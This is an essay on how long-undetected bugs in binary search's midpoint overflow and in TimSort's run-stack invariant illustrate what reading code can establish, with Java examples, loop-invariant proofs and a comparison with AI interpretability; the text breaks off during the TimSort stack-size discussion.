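# Long-hidden bugs in textbook algorithms and what they show about readable code and readable AI

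## What reading a program can establish

Binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, and TimSort, which puts a list in order, are two short and well-known programs. Their source code, the text that spells out each step for the machine in a language such as Java or Python, is public, and a great many students and professionals have read it. Both programs still contained bugs for years. That history bears on a proposal by some AI safety researchers to build AI out of explicit code. Most of today's AI systems are instead neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights, set by training. People cannot simply read off from the weights what such a system will do. How much explicit code would help depends on how much a person can learn about any program's behaviour by reading every line.

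The computer scientist Tony Hoare argued in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that all the properties of a program, and all the consequences of running it in a given environment, can in principle be deduced from its text alone. The claim depends heavily on both qualifications, "in principle" and "in a given environment". A year earlier, Edsger Dijkstra had described the practical difficulty in *A Case against the GO TO Statement*. What matters about a program is the process it produces, which unfolds over time, while the text is static. Dijkstra thought that people are good at grasping fixed relations and rather bad at picturing things that evolve.

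A reader can know what each instruction in a program does, what the whole program does on one particular input, or what it does on every permitted input. A patient reader can learn the first by studying the instructions, and the second by working through the program with pencil and paper. There are usually far too many permitted inputs to work through this way, but people generally want to know about all of them when they ask whether a program is right.

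### One small loop

An *algorithm* is a method stated in the abstract. To find the largest number in a list, go through the list from the start, keep hold of the largest number met so far, and report it at the end. An *implementation* is the code that carries out the method on a real machine. Here is one in Java:

```java
int largest(int[] a) {
    int m = a[0];
    int i = 1;
    while (i < a.length) {
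        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return m;
}
```

Java array positions start at 0, so `a[0]` is the first item. The variable `m` holds the largest number so far, and `i` is the position of the next item to look at. Tracing the program on the list 3, 9, 4 checks it for that list only. `m` goes from 3 to 9 and stays there, so the answer is 9, which is correct.

To say anything about all lists, one first has to say what "right" means. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, and for which inputs. The part about inputs is the *precondition*. In this case the list must hold at least one number, since an empty list has no largest item and the very first line would fail on it. The part about the result is the *postcondition*: the answer is the largest item in the list. Hoare's notation puts the two on either side of the program, and in the modern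 style it looks like this, with `n` for the length of the list:

`{n ≥ 1} largest {m = the largest of a[0], …, a[n−1]}`

If the precondition on the left is true when the program starts, the postcondition on the right is true when it finishes. Writing the right postcondition takes care. Suppose it required only that the answer be at least as large as every item in the list. A program that ignored the list and always returned the largest number the machine can represent would satisfy it.

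The step from one list to all lists goes through an *invariant*, a condition meant to hold every time execution reaches a given point. For this loop the point is the test `i < a.length`, and the invariant is:

*`m` is the largest of the first `i` items, and `i` is between 1 and `n`.*

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) sets out two requirements for a condition to be a loop invariant. The code before the loop must make the condition true, and each pass that starts with it true must also end with it true. The condition is then still true when the loop stops, however many passes there are.

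Before the loop, `i` is 1 and `m` is the first item, so `m` is the largest of the first `i` items. When a pass begins with the invariant true, the next item is `a[i]`. If it is larger than `m`, it is also larger than every earlier item, and `m` takes its value. Otherwise `m` is already the largest and doesn't change. Either way, `m` is now the largest of the first `i + 1` items, and adding 1 to `i` makes the invariant true again. The loop stops only when `i` is no longer less than `n`. Since the invariant also keeps `i` from exceeding `n`, `i` then equals `n`, and `m` is the largest item in the whole list. The loop does stop, because `n − i` shrinks by one on each pass and cannot drop below zero.

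That argument covers a list of three numbers or three million, without tracing the program's execution on any list. It also turns the moving process back into a fixed relation, the sort of thing Dijkstra thought people could handle. The invariant is briefly false, though, just after `m` takes a new value and before `i` goes up. Dijkstra's own example was a count of the people in a room, which is one short between someone walking in and the count going up.

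The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces it to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". He answered that the programmer should supply definite assertions, each of which someone else could check on its own. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) revisits Turing's comparison with a long addition. A checker who sees only the grand total has to redo the whole sum, but one who also has the column totals can check each column separately. In 1966, Peter Naur used what he called snapshots to verify a program for the same task as the loop above.

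Furia and colleagues suggest that understanding a loop means understanding its invariant, even for programmers who don't know the term. If so, a reader can follow every line of a loop without understanding it, because the code usually doesn't state the invariant. Java runs the code above whether or not anyone has worked out its invariant. Writing an invariant down doesn't make the code preserve it either, as the TimSort bug showed.

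### Numbers that wrap round

The proof took ordinary arithmetic for granted. Computers do something slightly different. A Java `int` occupies 32 bits, which allow 4,294,967,296 different patterns, and the language uses them for the whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a result falls outside that range, *integer overflow* occurs: Java keeps the lowest 32 bits and drops the rest, which amounts to adding or subtracting 4,294,967,296 until the result fits. So

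2,147,483,647 + 1 = −2,147,483,648.

When an integer overflows in Java, the program keeps running with the wrong value. Oracle's *Types, Values, and Variables*, a chapter of the official definition of Java, states that the integer operators do not indicate overflow, and gives an example in which a million times a million comes out as −727,379,968.

The loop above is safe because it only compares items and never adds them. If a programmer had written the comparison as `a[i] - m > 0`, a reader checking the code line by line would very likely accept it, because in school algebra it is the same condition as `a[i] > m`. But for the list −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the true difference is 4,000,000,000, which is too big for an `int` and wraps round to −294,967,296. That is not greater than zero, so `m` keeps its old value and the program returns the smaller number.

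Hoare had seen the issue in 1969, when he noted that on overflow a machine might stop, hold the result at the largest value it can represent, or wrap round. The rewritten loop would be correct on a machine that holds the result, since the difference would stay at 2,147,483,647, which is positive. The same text is wrong in Java, where the result wraps round. This is why Hoare cautioned that a proof holds only where the implementation obeys the rules of arithmetic the proof assumed.

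Programmers make such errors even though they know about overflow. According to the documentation of OpenJML, a tool that checks Java code against specifications, they tend to reason informally that no number large enough to cause trouble will ever turn up. Often they are right for a long time. The bug in binary search was an addition that relied on this assumption.

### Tests and proofs

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires. A *proof* is an argument, like the one for the loop, that covers every permitted input. In *formal verification*, a computer program checks each step of the proof.

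The difference would hardly matter if one could test every input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing every possible pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing the Java loop on every input is also impractical. There are about 18 billion billion lists of just two `int` values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. In practice, then, tests cover only a sample of inputs and can miss whole classes of awkward ones, so, as Dijkstra famously remarked, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

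Here is how that might go. Suppose the programmer had started the loop with `m = 0` and `i = 0`, which looks natural enough. Every test on a list of positive numbers would pass, however many the programmer ran. The list −5, −2 gives 0, a number that is not even in the list. An attempted proof would hit the problem almost at once, because after the first pass `m` is supposed to be the largest of the first one item, −5, and it is 0. (If the specification had allowed only lists without negative numbers, the same code would have been correct. Whether something is a bug depends on what the program was for.)

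Dijkstra's remark is a little too strong, as Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough possible inputs, tests can cover all of them. Otherwise, a small proof can sometimes show that the program treats every input in a class alike, so that one test per class is enough. The original loop only compares items, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Three items have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, so 13 tests would cover every list of three. Those tests would not be enough for the version with the subtraction, because its behaviour also depends on the sizes of the numbers. Someone has to look inside the program to know which case applies, so readable code is a real advantage here.

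Wayne stresses that a proof establishes only that code conforms to a specification, and the specification may be wrong. Hoare (2009) conceded the same point in *Retrospective*, forty years after his original paper, and said that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof against testing when each supports the other.

### From code to AI models

Machine learning researchers have their own vocabulary for this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the standard account, found that people were calling models "interpretable" without agreeing on what they meant. It distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent.

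*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and all the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

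These line up only roughly with the kinds of knowledge about programs. Decomposability is close to knowing what each instruction does. Simulatability is, strictly, the ability to work through one input at a time. For a very small model, that can be enough to cover every case. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limited their standard decision trees to a depth of six, and a tree of that depth that splits in two at each level has at most 64 paths, which a determined person could list. A loop that accepts lists of any length has no such limit on its paths. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge about training, which may leave open what the trained model does. The loop that starts from `m = 0` is wrong even though it is about as simulatable and decomposable as a program can be.

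Lipton also argued that no type of model is inherently transparent, because transparency depends on size too. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The use of these terms has since changed. Billa and colleagues use "algorithmic transparency" for models whose path from input to output can be examined, such as one that predicts from the most similar stored examples. Lipton used it for the training procedure. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) has a footnote, added after publication, that corrects its account of Lipton's scheme. The terms keep Lipton's meanings here.

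An AI system has *code-level transparency* if someone has written out every instruction in it and a person can read them. A neural network does not meet this definition. The code that runs it is fairly short and readable, and mostly multiplies and adds, but the output is determined by the weights, which no one wrote. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* raises the same objection to hopes for a simple, legible learning program. The program may start out short, but what it learns can end up looking like noise. If people can't read what it has learned, the program lacks code-level transparency, even if its original code is readable.

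*Transparent-by-construction AI* is AI built from the start out of parts people can read. *Transparent AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes existing "glass-box" models, which are understandable by design, from black boxes, which need extra techniques to explain them afterwards. One approach to explaining models afterwards is *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity.

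In *where are the people building agi in the non dumb way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Johannes C. Mayer argues for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, that is "inherently transparent to the operators". Mayer's model is the sorting program QuickSort, because people can look at its code and get a feel for its properties. An AGI would be vastly larger, but its designers could build it from components and sub-components small enough to understand. Someone who understood a component could probably also understand how it behaves inside a larger module.

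Specifications also matter when two pieces of a program are joined. Hoare's rule for joining them requires the first piece to guarantee what the second needs, and reading each piece separately does not check this. The loop above is correct for every non-empty list. Another component, just as short and clear, might correctly select all the patients with a fever and pass their temperatures to the loop. If nobody has a fever, the list is empty and the loop code fails on its first line.

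## Binary search and the overflow bug, 1946 to 2008

Binary search finds a given item, the *key*, in a sorted list. It compares the key with the middle item. If the middle item is too small, so is everything before it, and the search continues in the upper half. If it is too large, the search continues in the lower half. Each round roughly halves what remains, so a list of a million items takes at most 20 rounds, whereas checking each item from the start could take a million.

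Joshua Bloch, a Google engineer, had written the binary search in Java's standard library. In June 2006 he announced that it had been wrong for about nine years, and that nearly everyone else's was wrong too. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, printed the code, which runs as follows (with a semicolon that the post leaves out):

```java
int binarySearch(int[] a, int key) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = a.length - 1;
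    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = (low + high) / 2;
        int midVal = a[mid];
        if (midVal < key)
            low = mid + 1;
        else if (midVal > key)
            high = mid - 1;
        else
            return mid;
    }
    return -(low + 1);
}
```

The variables `low` and `high` hold the first and last positions where the key could still be. They start at 0 and the length minus one, which covers the whole list. The loop runs while at least one position is left. Each pass sets `mid` to the average of `low` and `high` (Java drops any half) and fetches the item there. If that item is smaller than the key, `low` moves to just after it. If it is larger, `high` moves to just before it. Otherwise the item equals the key, and the program returns its position.

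A search for the key 50 in the list 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 47, 60 shows how the code works. The positions run from 0 to 6, so the first `mid` is 3. The item there is 20, which is too small, so `low` becomes 4. The next `mid` is 5, where 47 is also too small, so `low` becomes 6. At position 6, the only one left, 60 is too large, so `high` becomes 5. Now `low` exceeds `high`, so the loop ends and the last line returns −(6 + 1), which is −7. A negative answer means that the key isn't in the list, and the 6 is the position where 50 would belong. The extra 1 is needed because a key that belongs at position 0 would otherwise give −0, which equals 0, and 0 means that the key is the first item.

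### An easy idea with a bad record

John Mauchly, one of the builders of the early computer ENIAC, described binary search in a lecture in 1946. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that every version published before 1960 worked only for lists whose length was one less than a power of two, such as 7 or 15. Those lengths are convenient because taking the middle item out of 7 leaves 3 on each side, and taking the middle out of 3 leaves 1. Dasdan credits Derrick Lehmer with the first general version, in 1960, but the computer scientist Jon Bentley wrote in *Programming Pearls* (1986) that the first version to work for all lengths appeared in 1962. On either date, the general version came at least 14 years after Mauchly's lecture.

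Bentley had also tried the problem on working programmers, in courses at Bell Labs and IBM. *Chapter 25* of the online book *The Art of Programming by July* quotes his account. He gave each class ample time to write a binary search, and almost everyone reported that their code was correct. They then spent thirty minutes testing it. Over several classes and more than a hundred people, ninety percent found bugs in their own programs, and Bentley wasn't always convinced that the other ten percent had none. *The elusive Binary Search* (2010) reports that when the passage circulated online again that year, Reddit users tried the exercise and failed at a similar rate, though this wasn't a controlled experiment.

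Textbooks did only somewhat better. Dasdan reports that a survey of twenty textbooks, published by Richard Pattis in 1988, found correct code for binary search in only five. A textbook program has usually had more readers than a classroom exercise, including reviewers and several years of students. The survey came out eighteen years before Bloch's post, so some of the five may well have contained the overflow bug.

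Bloch had good reason to be careful. He had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, where Bentley asked the new doctoral students to write a binary search and then dissected one of their attempts in front of the class. That attempt was broken, as were most of the others. Bloch learned from this to think hard about invariants.

### The proof in *Programming Pearls*

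Bentley's book contains a binary search that he proved correct and then tested. It works the same way as Bloch's, and the invariant is easy to state in terms of Bloch's variables:

*Every item before `low` is smaller than the key, and every item after `high` is larger.*

The invariant is true before the loop because there are no items before position 0 and none after the last position. Suppose it is true when a pass begins, and the item at `mid` is smaller than the key. The list is in order, so everything before `mid` is also smaller, and moving `low` to `mid + 1` keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning in reverse covers the case where the item is too large. If the loop ends without finding the key, `low` is greater than `high`, so every position in the list is either before `low` or after `high`, and the key can't be at any of them. The loop ends because each pass removes at least position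 `mid` from the range left to search.

The argument depends on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`. Otherwise, `a[mid]` may not exist, and a pass may not shrink the stretch being searched. Bloch quotes Bentley's reason for thinking `mid` does lie between them, which is that the line sets it to "the average of l and u, truncated down to the nearest integer" (`l` and `u` are Bentley's names for `low` and `high`). The average of two whole numbers does lie between them, but the program adds the numbers before halving, and with 32-bit integers that sum can wrap round. Bentley's proof was about mathematical integers, which have no upper limit.

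Bentley knew that his proof was incomplete. In *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, Bertrand Meyer quotes Bentley's original magazine column of 1983, in which Bentley called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would show that the program is free of run-time errors such as "word overflow". A word is the fixed group of bits in which a machine stores a number, so this is integer overflow. The question is the first exercise at the end of the chapter, as the notes on c'est la vie's *Programming Pearls* page show. Anyone who worked through it for a 32-bit machine would have had to prove that `low + high` never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and would have failed, because nothing in the program guarantees that for very long lists. Bloch knew the book well and was still shocked when he learned of the bug.

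### Two billion items

Suppose the list has 2,000,000,000 items and the key is somewhere in the upper half.

| Pass | `low` | `high` | `low + high` in Java | `mid` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,999,999,999 | 1,999,999,999 | 999,999,999 |
| 2 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,999,999,999 | −1,294,967,297 | −647,483,648 |

On the first pass, the item at position 999,999,999 is smaller than the key, so `low` becomes 1,000,000,000. On the second pass, `low + high` should be 2,999,999,999, but that is too large for an `int` and wraps round to −1,294,967,297. Half of that, with the fraction dropped, is −647,483,648. No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error. In C, the same mistake makes the program read unrelated memory, with unpredictable results. A key in the lower half causes no trouble, because `high` drops below a billion after the first pass and no later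 sum is large enough to overflow.

How short can a list be and still fail? Both `low` and `high` are at most the length minus one, so for a list of *n* items their sum is at most 2(*n* − 1). It overflows if it reaches 2³¹, which is 2,147,483,648. That requires

2(*n* − 1) ≥ 2³¹, and so *n* ≥ 2³⁰ + 1.

The smallest array length that can trigger the overflow is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. If the key is larger than every item in an array of that length, `low` rises until, on the 31st pass, `low` and `high` both equal 2³⁰. Their sum is 2³¹, which wraps to −2,147,483,648. Bloch's post puts the threshold at 2³⁰, which is one too low, because with 2³⁰ items the largest possible sum is 2,147,483,646, which does not overflow. A short bug report by the Java engineer Martin Buchholz, *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30*, gives the correct threshold, where `1<<30` is Java's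 way of writing 2³⁰.

At that minimum length, the search fails only for keys larger than the second-to-last item. Even a tester with a list that long who picked keys from it at random would almost certainly have missed the bug.

Most testers could not have had such a list. An `int` takes up four bytes, so 2³⁰ + 1 of them take 4,294,967,300 bytes. A machine with 32-bit memory addresses can refer to only 4,294,967,296 bytes, four too few. No test with a list of `int` values could have exposed the bug on such a machine. Bloch notes that lists of a billion items were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book and common at Google by 2006.

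Lists of single bytes need only a quarter of the space, and a user reached the limit that way. The bug archive of OpenJDK (2004), the project that now maintains Java's main implementation, holds the report, dated 11 May 2004. The user's example makes a list of 1,100,000,000 bytes, all zero except the last, which is 1, and searches for the 1. The program should have printed position 1,099,999,999. Instead it stopped with an error about position −1,064,671,149. Working through the passes by hand gives the same number: the sum first overflows on the sixth pass, when `low` is 1,065,625,000. (The number comes out exactly only with the library's own code, which halved the sum with `>> 1`, an operation that rounds down. The `/ 2` in Bloch's listing rounds towards zero and gives a position one higher.)

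The example fails every time on any machine with enough memory, although the report describes the bug as one that "can be reproduced rarely". The user also gave the correct fix and warned that the same mistake was in two other parts of the library, and possibly in others.

Even after the bug was widely known, testing for it was awkward. Buchholz wrote a test for the Java library and explained in a comment that a proper one needs too much memory. He included a command that sets aside 25 gigabytes, for anyone with "a really big machine". Triggering the bug in Java takes a huge list because Java numbers every list from 0. Meyer points out that a small list with high position numbers is enough in languages such as Eiffel, where a programmer can choose the first position. Searching a list of a hundred items numbered from 2,000,000,000 would cause an overflow on the first pass.

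### Repairing one line

Bloch gave two repairs for Java. The first replaces the average with `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is equal to it in ordinary algebra. Inside the loop, `low` is never negative and never greater than `high`, so the difference is between 0 and `high`, and adding half of it to `low` cannot give a result greater than `high`. Every step therefore stays within the range of an `int`. On the second pass through the two billion items, the difference is 999,999,999, half of it is 499,999,999, and `mid` correctly becomes 1,499,999,999. This depends on `low` and `high` being positions in a list. If they could be any two numbers and one was far below zero, the subtraction could overflow, as it did in the rewritten loop for finding the largest item.

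The second repair, `(low + high) >>> 1`, is also the one in the 2004 report. The addition can still overflow, but the sum of two non-negative `int` values is at most 4,294,967,294, which fits in 32 bits. Java uses the leftmost bit to mark a negative number, so the bits for 2,999,999,999 represent −1,294,967,297 as an `int`. The operator `>>>` moves every bit one place to the right and puts a 0 in the leftmost place. This halves the original sum and removes the minus sign, again giving 1,499,999,999. The old library code used `>>`, which also moves the bits right but fills the leftmost place with a copy of the old leftmost bit, so a negative number stays negative. The bug and its repair differ by one character, and a reader has to know what both operators do to the leftmost bit to tell which version is correct.

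C has no `>>>`, so Bloch's post gave C programmers a different line. Rusty Russell, a Linux developer, copied it out four days later in *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006):

`mid = ((unsigned) (low + high)) >> 1;`

An `unsigned` number in C can't be negative, and all its bits count towards its size. But the conversion to `unsigned` is outside the inner brackets, so C adds `low` and `high` as signed numbers and converts the sum afterwards. Java defines what happens when a signed sum overflows, but in C the result is *undefined behaviour*, which means that the C standard puts no requirement on what the program does next. On many systems the sum wraps round and the repair works, but a compiler is allowed to translate the program as if the overflow could never happen.

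Russell had other objections to the repair. He thought the real mistake was storing positions, which are never negative, in signed variables, and the repair only raised the limit by one bit. In his example, `low` is 2,400,000,000 and `high` is 2,400,000,100. Their sum is too large even for 32 unsigned bits and wraps to 505,032,804, so `mid` becomes 252,516,402. This is arguably worse than the original bug, because that position exists, so the program would read an item far outside the range it was searching and carry on. Russell conceded that using unsigned variables, as he preferred, takes extra work. The program needs a new way to report that the key is missing, and it must handle the empty list separately, because `high` would be 0 − 1, which wraps to 4,294,967,295.

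The software company Lockless Inc made the same complaint about unsigned addition and described how to avoid the overflow by working on the bits directly. A place where both numbers have a 1 counts in full towards the average, and a place where only one of them does counts half. In C the average is `(x & y) + (x ^ y) / 2`, which cannot overflow. Lockless prints the formula without the first pair of brackets, but C carries out `+` before `&`, so that version gives 0 as the average of 1 and 3.

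Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, raised the undefined behaviour with Bloch, who changed the C line in February 2008 to convert each number to unsigned before the addition. The first repair had stood for twenty months on a page that many programmers had visited to learn how to fix this bug. Bloch added, with a winking face, that now "we know that the program is correct". The new line has an extra closing bracket, which a compiler rejects at once, though it would normally have accepted the faulty addition without a warning.

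### Algorithm, implementation or language

Bloch's title declared nearly all binary searches broken, and some programmers objected to the word "broken". Two days later, *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* argued that nothing is logically wrong with averaging `low` and `high`. Ruby automatically moves numbers that grow too large for one format to a bigger one, so the same line works there. The post suggested that a good enough compiler might rewrite the calculation automatically. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006), published the same day, was blunter and called languages with machine arithmetic broken.

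The best argument for this side comes from Meyer's account. When the bug occurs, both ends of the search fit in an `int`, and so does the midpoint, but the sum of the two ends doesn't. The sum is only a step in computing the midpoint, so a programmer thinking about the problem has no reason to think about whether the sum will fit.

However, the library routine was written in Java, and Java's integer arithmetic is explicitly defined to wrap round. Meyer himself concludes that people must judge programs as they run on real computers, rather than on ideal ones. The abstract method of halving a sorted list is still correct. The bug was in an implementation of it that many people had written.

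A third answer depends on the specification. *Does your binary search work?* (2006), a Microsoft blog post, passed on Bloch's warning, and a reader replied that his own search did work because he had listed the maximum length among its limitations. It had not occurred to him to remove the limit. His defence is fair, because if the precondition limits the list to 2³⁰ items, Bentley's proof holds on a 32-bit machine and the old line is correct. The same defence doesn't excuse the Java library, which accepted the user's list of 1.1 billion bytes and then failed on it. In December 2006 Karen Lanrap (2006) found the same flaw in the standard library of the language D and asked whether it was a bug or only of academic interest. The first reply was that using an `int` there was most likely a bug.

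The old line is still in wide use. Dasdan points out that Python's standard library, as of version 3.13, computes the midpoint of its binary search as `(lo + hi) // 2`. The line is correct there because Python's integers grow as needed, but Dasdan calls it vulnerable because programmers may copy it into C, Java or Rust. "Vulnerable" seems a strong word for code that works, but the worry about copying is reasonable. A reader can't tell whether the line is correct without knowing which language it is written in.

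### Five wrong versions

The overflow bug needs a billion items. Most wrong binary searches fail on one or two. Meyer demonstrates this with a quiz, a series of plausible programs that the reader has to judge. Lists in the quiz are numbered from 1, and a result of 0 means that the key is absent. The first five versions are all wrong:

| Version | List | Key | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | The loop never ends |
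| 2 | 0 | 0 | The program reports that the key is absent |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | The program reads position 3 of a two-item list |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | The program reports that the key is absent |
| 5 | a very long one | a large one | The sum overflows |

Version 1 moves the lower end of the search to the middle position instead of the position after it. When only positions 1 and 2 are left, their average rounds down to 1, so the lower end stays where it was and the next pass is identical to the last. The mistake is easy to overlook because the same instruction makes progress on longer stretches.

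Version 2 fails on a one-item list because the loop stops as soon as one position is left, without examining it. As printed on Meyer's site, the program also has a much more serious bug that prevents it from finding anything in any list. It checks whether the middle item is *less than or equal to* the key before it checks whether the two are equal. The first check already catches every equal item, so the instruction that records a find never runs.

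Version 4 is wrong, but so is Meyer's main argument against it. He searches the list 0, 0 for the key 1 and says that the program returns 3, a position that doesn't exist. His trace of the loop correctly ends at 3, but the program's last line accepts a position only if it is no greater than the length of the list, which is 2. The result therefore stays at 0, which is correct because 1 isn't in the list. Meyer mentions in passing that one could also search for 0. That search does break the program, which again returns 0 although both items match.

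Binary search is difficult partly because there are two sensible ways to mark the upper end of the search, and they need different code. In Bloch's program, `high` is the last position still being searched, so the loop continues while `low <= high`, and `high` moves to `mid - 1`. In Meyer's later versions, the upper end, `j`, is the first position after the range being searched, so the loop continues only while the lower end, `i`, is less than `j`, and `j` moves to the middle position itself. Dasdan recommends choosing one convention and deriving everything else from it. The line `high = mid` would look natural enough in Bloch's program, but the loop would never end once a single position was left and the item there was too large.

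Version 6 repairs the overflow, and Meyer presents it as correct, barring typing errors. The version on his site begins with `i` at 1 and `j` at *n* + 1, where *n* is the length of the list, and it is correct. The copy in Communications of the ACM, the magazine whose website first ran the quiz, begins with `i` at 0 and `j` at *n*. These are the usual starting values for a list numbered from 0, but in this program they are a bug. The search never examines the last item, so it reports that 2 is absent from the list 1, 2. Given a list of one item, it tries to read position 0, which doesn't exist. The same starting values appear one section later on Meyer's site, in a copy he describes as identical to version 6 except for the variable names.

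Meyer invites readers to check the program with AutoProof, an automatic proof tool, but a proof of one version doesn't apply to a copy with different starting values. His invariant does expose the slip. It requires every item from position `j` onwards to be larger than the key, even before the first pass. If `j` starts at *n* + 1, there are no such items, so the invariant holds. If `j` starts at *n*, the last item must already be larger than the key, but the program hasn't compared it with anything yet.

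## TimSort and the invariant that did not hold, 2002 to 2015

The bug in TimSort is in the algorithm, so it does not depend on the language, unlike the overflow in binary search, which goes away in a language whose integers grow as needed. TimSort's designer stated an invariant and argued briefly that it always holds. Programmers copied the invariant into other languages along with the code, and no one told Java's maintainers that it was false until 2013.

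### Runs and merges

TimSort is named after Tim Peters, who wrote it for Python in July 2002. In *Sorting*, an email to Python's other developers, Peters (2002) pointed out that researchers usually test sorting programs on random data, which people almost never have in real life. A real list is often partly in order already, like a sorted list with ten new entries at the end, and a sort that takes advantage of this can save a lot of work. Peters also wanted the sort to be *stable*, meaning that items that compare as equal keep their original order. If someone sorts a list of people by zip code and then by name, people with the same name should stay in zip code order. Python's existing sort didn't guarantee this, and Peters heard more complaints about that than about any other part of the sort.

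Eleven days later Peters published a long description of the design under the user name tim_one (2002), in *python/dist/src/Objects listsort.txt,NONE,1.1*. The program goes through the list once from left to right and divides it into *runs*, stretches that are already in order. A run can go up, with each item at least as large as the one before it, or strictly down, and the program reverses downward runs in place. A downward run can't contain equal items, because reversing it would change their order and make the sort unstable.

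Natural runs in a random list are usually very short, and merging many tiny runs is slow. The program therefore extends any short run to a minimum length by inserting the items that follow it, using a binary search to find each one's place. The minimum depends on the length of the list. For all but short lists, it is between 32 and 64 in Python and between 16 and 32 in Java. Peters explains why it varies with the example of a random list of 2,112 items. With a minimum of 32, there would probably be 66 runs. The first 64 would merge evenly into a run of 2,048 items, and the program would then have to merge only 64 leftover items into it. With a minimum of 33, there are 64 runs, and every merge joins two runs of the same length.

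To *merge* two runs, the program repeatedly compares the first remaining item of each and takes the smaller. It can merge only neighbouring runs. If three runs in a row have 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 items, merging the two outer ones could move an item past an equal item in the middle run, which would make the sort unstable.

Peters also had to decide when to merge runs. Waiting lets the program exploit patterns that appear later in the list, while merging early lets it use the newest run while that run is still in the processor's fastest memory. The program can't wait too long, because it has only a fixed amount of space to record unmerged runs. It records each run's start and length on the *run stack*, a list of unmerged runs with the newest on top.

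Peters settled on a compromise. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the lengths of the last three runs on the stack, with *C* the newest. The program keeps merging until

*A* > *B* + *C* and *B* > *C*.

If *A* is too short, the program merges *B* with whichever of *A* and *C* is smaller. If only *B* is too short, it merges *B* with *C*. At the end of the list, it merges everything still unmerged.

De Gouw, Rot and colleagues, the team that later tried to prove TimSort correct, give a small example in *Showing that Android’s, Java’s and Python’s sorting algorithm is broken* (2015), ignoring the minimum run length. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 1, 0, 4 has runs of 5, 3 and 2 items. Since 5 is not greater than 3 + 2, and 2 is smaller than 5, the program merges the last two runs into 0, 0, 1, 1, 4. That leaves two runs of 5 items. The older run is not longer than the newer one, so the program merges them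 too, and the list is in order.

### From Python to Java and Android

Python has used TimSort as its standard sort since 2003. Java adopted it in version 7 for lists of objects, such as names or dates, and sorts plain numbers in another way. Joshua Bloch translated Peters's code from C, tested it and tuned it. He had written Java's old sorting program in 1997, as well as the library's faulty binary search. According to the OpenJDK entry that proposed the change, TimSort was up to 25 times as fast as the old sort on highly ordered lists and about equally fast on random ones.

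Android included the Java version, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that sort with TimSort well into the billions. Like the Java version, the versions in the search library Apache Lucene and the language Haskell had the bug.

In Java, the function `mergeCollapse` decides what to merge after each new run. In outline, with Peters's letters for the last three runs, it works like this:

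```
while two or more runs are waiting:
    if there is an A, and A <= B + C:
        if A < C:  merge A with B
        else:      merge B with C
    else if B <= C:
        merge B with C
    else:
        stop    // Invariant is established
```

After each merge, the letters stand for the new last three runs. If only two runs are waiting, they are *B* and *C*. The Java code keeps the lengths of the waiting runs in the array `runLen`, oldest first, and their number in `stackSize`. The loop ends when both conditions are true for the last three runs.

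The comment above this function lists the two conditions and includes a stronger claim, that "the invariants are guaranteed to hold" for all the earlier runs on the stack because the program calls the function every time it adds a run.

### Why a short stack seemed to be enough

If every run on the stack satisfies the invariant, each run is longer than the two newer runs next to it combined. From newest to oldest, the lengths therefore grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two and the numbers increase by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. Since the runs don't overlap, their lengths can't add up to more than the length of the list, so even an enormous list has room for only a few dozen runs. The program can then set aside a small, fixed stack without running out of space.

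Python's C code set aside 85 places for every list. Priima (2015), in *8072909*, quotes the comment beside that number, which calls it ridiculously large and good for a list of 2⁶⁴ elements. Java was more economical and chose the size of the stack according to the length of the list:

| Length of the list | Places Java originally set aside | Places needed if the invariant holds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 5 | 4 |
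| 120 to 1,541 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,542 to 119,150 | 19 | 18 |
| 119,151 or more | 40 | 39 |

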